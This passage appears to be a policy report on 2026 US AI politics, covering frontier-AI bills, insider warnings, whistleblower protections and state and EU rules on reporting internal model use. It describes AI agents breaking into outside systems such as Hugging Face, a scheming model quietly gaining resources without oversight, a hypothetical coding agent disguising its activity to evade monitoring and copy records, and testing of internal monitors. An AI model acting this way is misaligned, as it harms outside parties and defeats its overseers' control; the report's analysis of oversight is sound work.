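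The result changes what Congress can find out much more than what it can enact. From January, Democrats will chair the committees, and a committee majority can usually issue subpoenas without Republican help. Most bills, however, need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Trump, who has dismissed the idea that AI will take over the world as a "hoax", could also veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. At least 31 Republican representatives (or slightly fewer, if Democrats won the undecided seats) and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat.

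Democrats have promised many investigations, and Senator Ed Markey joked that they would have to plant new forests to print all the subpoenas. They plan, among other things, to ask how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A congressional committee, like the Federal Trade Commission, could demand OpenAI's internal messages about its agents. A committee can also publish what it obtains, so the public might see the messages sooner than if the commission demanded them. But the first target is Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. Members of both parties questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December about chips reaching China. That inquiry may take up much of the time members have for AI.

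It is unclear who would lead the investigations of AI companies. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, has not ruled one out. Some incoming chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. The anonymous Democrat who disagreed with Coxon supports the idea because it would save other committees' staff from having to learn about AI. This would be efficient, but it could leave most of Congress knowing no more about AI than it does now.

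Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December. The day before, Hickok and Rotenberg had asked whoever won to hold public hearings early in the new Congress and set a timetable for legislation.

### The bills

By 4 December members had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

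| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Main power or duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Duties to disclose and report, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

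Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest and the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive. The order may be different if the bills are ranked by how much the public would learn. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with Obernolte, would have required companies to publish information about their frontier models, write plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revised version expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised version.

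Under the MONITOR Act, customers would at least know that officials had approved any advanced model on sale, which they often can't learn now. The SAFE AI Act would do the most to inform the government, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them even internally. The time when only a company knows about a new ability (G − I in the formula for disclosure lag) could then shrink to almost nothing. The public would find out sooner only if officials or companies had to publish the evaluators' findings.

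Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further, with a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). Their summary defined superintelligence to include systems that only match human cognitive performance, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under that definition, the ban would cover what most people call AGI, which companies are openly trying to build.

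### More talk, few decisions

By August 2026 the current Congress had passed only one AI bill, which was against sharing sexual deepfakes and "revenge porn", according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. Eleven bills from a broader package by Obernolte and Trahan got through the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. On 16 September, before the House left to campaign, a bipartisan group of representatives urged House leaders to respond to what they called "warning shots" (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, 2026).

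In the Senate, the most promising talks took place in private. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Anthropic, some Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself, while OpenAI was more supportive (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). Voters could not judge who was right, because the senators had not published a text. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Kennedy tried to pass his own bill, which would keep AI agents under human control, more quickly by asking for unanimous consent. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it by objecting.

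The debate has still changed what members propose. In July, the original FRONTIER Act would have overridden for three years some state laws on how companies build AI models. By December, none of the main bills would override a stronger state law. The SAFE AI Act would let a regulator restrict automated AI research, a subject that few members had mentioned a year earlier. But the executive branch and the companies decided who could use new models in 2026, and Congress learned of some of those decisions from the news.

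A new law would also be slow to take full effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If the next Congress passed it in its first month, those measures would begin in July 2028.

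## Employees and chief executives who spoke out in 2026

Many members of Congress took up AI in September 2026 because people who build it had started saying publicly that it might kill everyone. Employees of several companies had made a more cautious joint request in July. On 8 September a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a much starker warning, and within four days Dario Amodei had called for slower progress and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed.

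### What each of them asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from late July, employees of the leading AI companies wrote that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control, because the companies could be close to automating their own research. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing that work. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their number later passed 1,300, and OpenAI and Anthropic officially backed them, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

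The signers wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this distinction let people sign even if they disagreed about whether it was time to slow down. Sanger and Volz dropped the distinction in their New York Times article, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, and described the statement as a call for the industry to slow down.

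Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of quietly carrying on with their work. He was optimistic about agreements between US companies, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

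Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces the reply, in which he added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from present models low. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) says his figure assumes no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown, but the quoted reply does not include that condition. The same article reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without such measures. Both figures are personal judgements that nobody can calculate from data.

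Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his fear that within 6–12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, common limits agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

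Altman and Musk responded within hours, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

| Who | Date in 2026 | Request or promise | Slower progress now? |
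|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of AI companies | late July | US support for developing international tools to control the pace | No |
| Coxon | 8 September | Researchers should demand different conditions; a temporary ban may be necessary | Yes, if needed to stop a global race |
| Hubinger | by 9 September | None | No request |
| Amodei | 12 September | Evaluators, common limits, talks with authoritarian governments | Yes, but no halt |
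| Altman | 12 September | Agreed on pacing and promised evaluators at OpenAI | Yes, without details |
| Musk | from 12 September | "Dario is right"; companies could hold back new capabilities | Not in research |

Musk's suggestion might protect the public from misuse, but it would widen the knowledge gap, because companies would keep developing new AI abilities and fewer people outside would see them.

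### Old beliefs and new facts

In May 2023, TIME reported that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, had signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority. Coxon was not the first to resign over this risk in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February with a warning about a world in peril (NE Herald, *'World in peril'*, 2026). Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon and complained that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety" (Singh, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, 2026).

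Coxon disclosed almost no new facts. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners under pressure. His main claim from private knowledge was that senior people expressed more fear to colleagues than to the press.

The important new facts of 2026 were the break-ins by AI agents and the companies' reports that AI was speeding up their own research. These facts moved some politicians. On 3 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called the break-ins a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), but they had been following the subject for years.

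Members of Congress had known about the Hugging Face break-in for seven weeks when Coxon resigned, but Sanger and Volz write that many still thought of AI mainly in terms of unpopular data centres. Solender reported that a rush of proposals followed Coxon's posts. The summer recess may have delayed a response to the break-in, and the break-in probably made Coxon easier to believe. Representative Josh Gottheimer, for example, called the break-in a "real warning sign" in the week after the resignation.

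The response to Jan Leike's posts on leaving OpenAI in 2024 suggests how much circumstances affected the attention Coxon received. Leike was much more senior than Coxon, but by 13 September Coxon's posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, also noted that others had said much the same before without attracting such attention.

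Part of the answer may be that Coxon's warning cost him money. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares, so he had little financial reason to promote the company. He did still own shares in OpenAI. Reporters also did not get the usual denial from his former boss, Amodei, who said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

### What the companies changed

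Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the time Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. These outsiders get roughly the same access as employees, so they can check how a company trains a model as well as test the finished one. Altman promised the same at OpenAI, and the accord that companies signed with Trump in September included similar steps.

OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This is the best evidence that employees could affect a release that autumn, though they may have objected internally rather than in public.

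In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers needed to copy it. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He said Anthropic had decided on it "recently", but not whether that was before or after the company sold shares to the public on 19 November.

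Anthropic also agreed to try a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60–90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated what these measures would achieve:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks before AI research is fully automated |
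| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months before AI research is fully automated |

The six-week delay has little effect in this model because Anthropic's other research continues. A waiting period would have more effect because it would apply to each new AI model. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low, and all the estimates are very uncertain. He works for the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown and so may be inclined to find Anthropic's steps too small, but his reasoning about the waiting period seems sound.

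Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped developing more capable models. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Companies have not agreed on common limits to the pace of progress. The White House is moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small step towards international coordination.

### What keeps employees quiet

The July statement contained no company secrets, and two of the largest employers endorsed it. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers (24%) withheld their names from the public, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*.

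In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise itself, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified to the Senate in 2026, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares away. OpenAI soon dropped the terms and released most former staff from their promises.

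The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". According to The Hill, they wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism about risk and to provide an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts. If those routes failed, they wanted to be able to go public without punishment.

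Employees who are free to criticize their company must usually still keep its information confidential. Hubinger could publish his estimate of the danger, but he would have needed permission to publish unreleased test results that supported it. The public therefore tends to hear insiders' conclusions without the evidence and has to decide whom to trust.

Money and immigration status also discourage employees from speaking out. Employees generally receive shares that vest over several years, and lose any unvested shares if they leave. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled professionals, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Nobody knows how many AI researchers stay silent for these reasons. Some foreign staff do speak out, including an Anthropic employee who mentioned being a foreign national in a signed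 comment on the July statement.

Loyalty may matter just as much at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that people there understand the danger but believe no one else will act responsibly. Anyone who believes this has a reason not to embarrass the company, since a setback would help rivals they trust less.

### An employee who knows of no broken law

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in California sees test results for an unreleased model and fears it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company has followed its own safety policy and, as far as she knows, has broken no law. The signers of the 2024 letter had such cases in mind when they argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct.

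California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, improves her position. It protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The risk must be foreseeable and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. She could report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to investigate. The company could not punish her for reporting or use a contract to prevent her from doing so, and it would have to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

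But this part of SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably protect the engineer if she runs safety tests, but not if she trains models and happened to see the results. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation.

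Neither law would protect her if she gave the results to a journalist. She could post her opinion without the results, as Hubinger did, but her employer might still be able to fire her.

SB 53 might not have protected Coxon himself. He moved from pretraining to safety research only a week before he resigned, so the law may have covered him for that week at most. He also feared a race towards systems that don't exist yet, and a court might not consider that danger specific. Weak legal protection would not have stopped him from resigning and stating his opinion, but it would have mattered if he had wanted to hand over documents and keep his job.

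In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. The bill would cover employees and contractors whatever their role, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. It would therefore protect the engineer in either job if she went to her managers, a regulator or Congress, but not if she leaked to the press. Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the new Congress begins in January.

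### Warnings to investors

To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to explain in a prospectus what makes them a risky investment, as US securities law requires. Investors can sue if the prospectus misstates something important or misleads them by leaving something out. A chief executive's essay does not have to cover everything an investor would need to know.

Hindustan Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's prospectus warned of catastrophic risks to humanity as well as economic disruption. The regulator's staff could have known about such warnings sooner, because Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft by 1 June, at least four months before the public saw any version.

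Prospectuses contain many warnings because adding one is easy, while omitting one can lose the company a lawsuit. Some wording about AI is already routine. Microsoft, for example, has told shareholders since 2018 that AI algorithms may be flawed. Anthropic's warning about humanity goes well beyond this, so its lawyers are unlikely to have copied it from an ordinary software company. Extinction is also an odd risk to list for investors, since they couldn't avoid it by not buying the shares. But prospectus warnings rarely state how likely a danger is or when it might arrive, and Hubinger's short post was more informative on both points.

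Securities law is more useful for events that have already happened. US courts have ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing a problem as possible when it has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue such a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over a data-security flaw that the company had found but not disclosed. An AI company whose agents have broken into outside systems would therefore take a legal risk if it told investors only that this might happen.

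A stock market listing also helps employees, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders. If the engineer's company told investors that a danger was remote while its own tests indicated otherwise, she could report the contradiction to her managers, a federal agency or Congress, whether or not managing AI risks was her job. She would have to present a danger to the public as a deception of shareholders, and that would not work if the company had adequately warned the shareholders.

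### The case against the alarm

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Coxon's warnings a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public" into accepting burdensome regulation. No public evidence shows that Anthropic coordinated Coxon's posts, and Coxon suggested a possible ban that the company opposes. Nvidia's Jensen Huang blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up fear. Huang has an interest in the matter because AI companies buy Nvidia's chips.

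The companies' interests also deserve suspicion. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and xAI had raised $20 billion to expand, while their leaders called for slower progress. Large companies can also afford to comply with rules that might ruin small ones. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reported that Amodei had replied to this charge in August by saying that Anthropic supported policies that would slow the leading companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. He also argued that honesty about risks was right in itself and no worse for public trust than avoiding the subject.

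In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the premise of the debate. He thinks the problem is a few eccentric companies and how they pursue AI, rather than AI progress itself. If he is right, proof that their leaders sincerely fear superintelligence would not be reassuring.

Critics also ask why people who fear their own product keep making it. The companies answer that no one can safely slow down alone (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Invented numbers show when this answer works. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads the race and 12% if a careful one does. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of leading, the risk falls to

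0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 20% = 16%

In that case, joining makes sense. But if the extra competitor makes everyone hurry, adding 5 percentage points to the risk, the total is 21% and the careful company should have stayed out. Amodei concedes in his second essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he believes Anthropic's influence on its rivals has outweighed this. Coxon told Axios that the company's fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and could help justify pushing ahead.

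China makes the argument harder to settle. Amodei thinks an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but he also writes that US companies' models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips as well as talks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Lifland expects safe superintelligence to take many years of slower progress, longer than any likely American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the US was serious, then try to negotiate. If China raced ahead anyway, he would resume research, but only as fast as the US needed to avoid losing.

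An agreement among US companies would at least remove their fear of losing ground to one another. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government help, because antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on. This gives companies a good reason to ask the government to act, but it also lets them support a slowdown in public while waiting for the government to make it possible.

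Their private conversations with officials would be a better test. Michael Garcia, a policy official at the federal cybersecurity agency until June, told The New York Times that technology executives had phoned the president to complain about possible new policies, and that some policies were then changed or dropped. The article doesn't name the executives, so readers can't tell whether any of them later called publicly for a slowdown.

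## Laws that make companies report on AI they use internally

Employees who know what an unreleased model can do are rarely free to publish the evidence, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses or is required to report. Many AI rules apply only once a company sells or releases a model, and by then its staff may have used it for weeks. California, New York and the European Union have begun to ask large developers about that earlier period, but most of the answers go to officials.

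### Why rules tied to release miss internal use

In April 2025 Apollo Research argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that advanced AI differs from products that can hurt only their buyers, because the company that builds a model may be its most important user. Waiting until release to regulate makes sense for those products, but staff can give an internal AI model permissions that customers never get, with fewer safeguards, and can use it for AI research. If that research puts the company further ahead than sales would, the company has a reason to release less. Some models might then be used only inside the company and never trigger a rule about release.

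Apollo concentrates on two dangers. One is loss of control through automated research. Suppose a model is *scheming*, secretly pursuing goals its makers did not intend. If the company doesn't notice and uses the model to develop its successors or do safety research, the model can gain access to more and more of the company's resources without oversight. The other danger is concentration of power. AI research might speed up so sharply inside one company that the company gains abilities no government knows about or has prepared for, and it could use them to weaken democratic institutions.

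Both fears were largely hypothetical in 2025. In the break-ins of 2026, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which showed that a model can harm outsiders without being on sale. The break-ins are not evidence that a model has sabotaged its successors, and the fear about political power is still supported only by argument.

Apollo recommended several layers of protection, so that one might catch what another missed. Companies would test models for scheming before using them internally, and would limit which staff could use them and for what. An oversight board and a separate team would supervise those decisions. Selected staff and government agencies would get a system card before internal use began, but the public would not. Companies would also plan with governments for emergencies. Apollo suggested that governments could offer companies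 energy and better security in exchange for the information.

Apollo also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the US and the EU, and found that most used "deploy" loosely enough to cover internal use. Five months later, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defined deploying a model more narrowly, as making it available to a third party, and addressed internal use through separate duties.

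The definition can also matter before a public launch. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it gives a model to its first few customers, unless those customers are mainly developing or evaluating it. Anthropic's early customers had Claude Mythos Preview by 26 March 2026, and the system card came out on 7 April. The card was late if those customers were mainly using the model to repair their own software rather than evaluating it.

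### The three sets of rules

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CalMatters (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes much of its wording from SB 53. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares a similar Illinois law with the other two.

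The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is compulsory. Most of the leading Western developers signed the chapter on safety, but Meta refused.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
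| Report on internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | The same | How the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Around a model's release, then after important changes |
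| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| What the public sees | The company's safety framework, risk summaries at release, and anonymised yearly incident figures from 2027 | The same, with yearly figures from 2028, plus a list of registered developers | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

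Neither state specifies what an assessment of internal use must contain. A large developer can't skip the assessment, because its published framework has to describe how it assesses these risks, and it can be fined for ignoring that framework. But the developer writes the framework and can choose to promise little in it.

Three months is also a long time compared with the weeks that a model may spend inside a company before release. Suppose that summaries are due every 91 days and that a company starts using a model on a random day, then releases it six weeks (42 days) later. The chance that no summary falls due in between is

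1 − 42/91 ≈ 54%

In more than half of such cases, then, officials would get the first summary that could mention the model only after its release.

California's officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the list of documents they may share does not include the summaries about internal use. New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) lets New York's officials share both. Both states exempt these documents from public-records requests, although New York's exemption for the summaries cites the wrong section of the law. A judge would probably treat that as a drafting error, and either way the state could try to withhold trade secrets under its ordinary rules.

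Every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents, but both states fine only those with more than $500 million in revenue. A well-funded start-up could therefore train a frontier model and conceal an incident without being fined under either law. Even an AI developer with $20 billion in revenue would risk at most $1 million for hiding an incident from California, compared with up to $600 million in the EU.

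The EU asks companies the most specific question about internal use, but they mostly answer it when the model goes on sale. The AI Act mainly regulates models offered on the EU market, so a company that only uses a model internally may have no obligations to the AI Office. A company that plans to sell a model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will exceed 10²⁵ operations. European officials can therefore learn that a model is coming before anyone has used it, though not what it can do.

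### Which incidents count

California and New York share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
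4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

As far as anyone knows, the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could have applied. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages in a service meant for something else, but lawyers could dispute whether that was deception and whether it showed a higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the year's best-known AI incident to California. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high bar for reporting.

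The EU's code has a lower threshold. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is hurt, and gives companies five days to report them. Signatories also agree to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, explains that this information is easily lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. That duty addresses the problem Anthropic had in July, when evidence of three break-ins had gone unread in its test records.

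Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the state to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. This closely matches what OpenAI's own agents had done. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the law. The recommendations were due on 16 November and could form the basis of a special legislative session.

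### A worked example

Suppose a large developer with offices in California and New York starts using a new model internally on Monday 1 February 2027, when all three sets of rules will be in force. It has signed the EU's code and plans to sell the model in Europe. On 22 February the model, working as a coding agent, disguises its activity to evade the company's monitoring, enters another firm's servers and copies customer records. At 9 a.m. on 24 February an engineer finds logs that make this the most likely explanation. Investigators confirm it on 1 March, and the company releases the model on 15 March, after six weeks of internal use. Assume the company accepts that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

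| Date | What the company owes | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February, 9 a.m. | Incident report to New York, 72 hours after the engineer had good reason to believe it | New York's new office, and any agency it tells |
| 1 March | Incident report to the EU, five days after the company learned that its model was involved | The AI Office, and perhaps national authorities |
| 11 or 16 March | Incident report to California, 15 days after "discovering" the incident | The Office of Emergency Services, and any agency it tells |
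| 15 March | Public transparency report, with summaries of risk assessments | Everyone, but the report need not mention the incident |
| 31 March, if it reports by calendar quarter | Summaries about internal use to both states | The same two state offices |
| 1 January 2028 | Nothing; the two states produce their yearly reports | Lawmakers, and probably the public, without the company's name |

SB 53 doesn't define "discover", so the California report has two possible due dates. It is due on 11 March if the engineer's logs count as discovery, or on 16 March, the day after release, if discovery means the end of the investigation. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* advises company lawyers to settle the definition for themselves. New York avoided this problem by starting the reporting period when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. That wording would also make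 it harder for a company to claim ignorance while some of its staff have seen the evidence, as happened at OpenAI in May 2026.

The yearly reports would arrive 311 days after the engineer found the logs. The people whose records the model copied might learn of the theft sooner, because ordinary data-breach laws require firms to notify them, but only if the firm that lost the records knows about it. In the meantime, the developer could stay silent about the incident, but it could not publicly claim that the model had never evaded its controls, because both states ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

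Most of these duties would not apply if the model had deceived no one and had reached the other firm through a connection that staff left open by mistake. Probably neither state would count that as a critical safety incident, so only the EU would require a report within days.

### What a useful report would contain

The state laws require summaries but don't specify what they should contain. Jacob Charnock and three co-authors tried to address this in a 2026 paper, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, which proposes disclosures in four categories and sets out the risks of each.

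| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main risks of disclosing it | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; the share of computing they use | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up in response | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay; publish only rough figures |
| Usage | The tasks models do; how long they work without human direction | Rivals learn about its working methods; critics learn how little people check | Publish a general description and give details to trusted outsiders |
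| Safeguards | How the company monitors models and has tried to defeat its own monitoring | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to avoid detection | Redact the public version and share the rest securely |
| Governance | Who can use the models; which uses are banned | Companies examine themselves less closely, or cite rivals' weaker rules to excuse their own | Let outside reviewers keep their findings confidential |

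Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that they think require little effort and are fairly safe: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, what worrying behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of AI changes significantly.

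The share of changes reviewed is probably the most informative of the four, since it would show how much of its research a company had handed over to AI. But it could mislead if reported without the totals. If people review all 1,000 changes made in a month, and AI then raises the total to 10,000 while they still review 1,000, the share falls from 100% to 10% even though they are doing as much work as before. The unreviewed changes would still be a real danger, but readers would need the totals to see why the share fell.

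Charnock and colleagues also reject Apollo's definition of internal deployment, which covers only models that nobody outside the company can use. They include any model that a company uses for sensitive work such as research or training, even if customers have it too. The Hugging Face break-in supports this broader definition, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part, had gone on sale days earlier.

In April 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a more detailed guide, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues. It proposes a single format that would satisfy all three sets of rules, and it concentrates on AI that misbehaves on its own and insiders who misuse it. For each threat, a company would describe the means, motive and opportunity. The company would update the report whenever something undermined its *safety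 case*, the written argument that its use of a model is safe enough. A large jump in ability would require a full report, while a quarter with little change might need only a short confirmation that the old argument still held.

Relying on an old safety case for new uses of AI would save work, but the company would be judging whether its own argument still held. Charnock and colleagues would therefore make the company report new uses in sensitive work even if it thought the old safety case covered them. Acharya and Delaney, in earlier work from the same institute, also called for outside evaluation.

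Outsiders can't easily check such reports. Charnock and colleagues admit this but think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. This is too optimistic, because a record helps only if someone eventually learns the truth, and a company can leave out an awkward fact without writing anything false. Their stronger evidence comes from outside testing. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) also let METR use the strongest models they had in-house, for a risk assessment that it published in May 2026. The companies took part in both exercises voluntarily.

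### Telling officials or telling everyone

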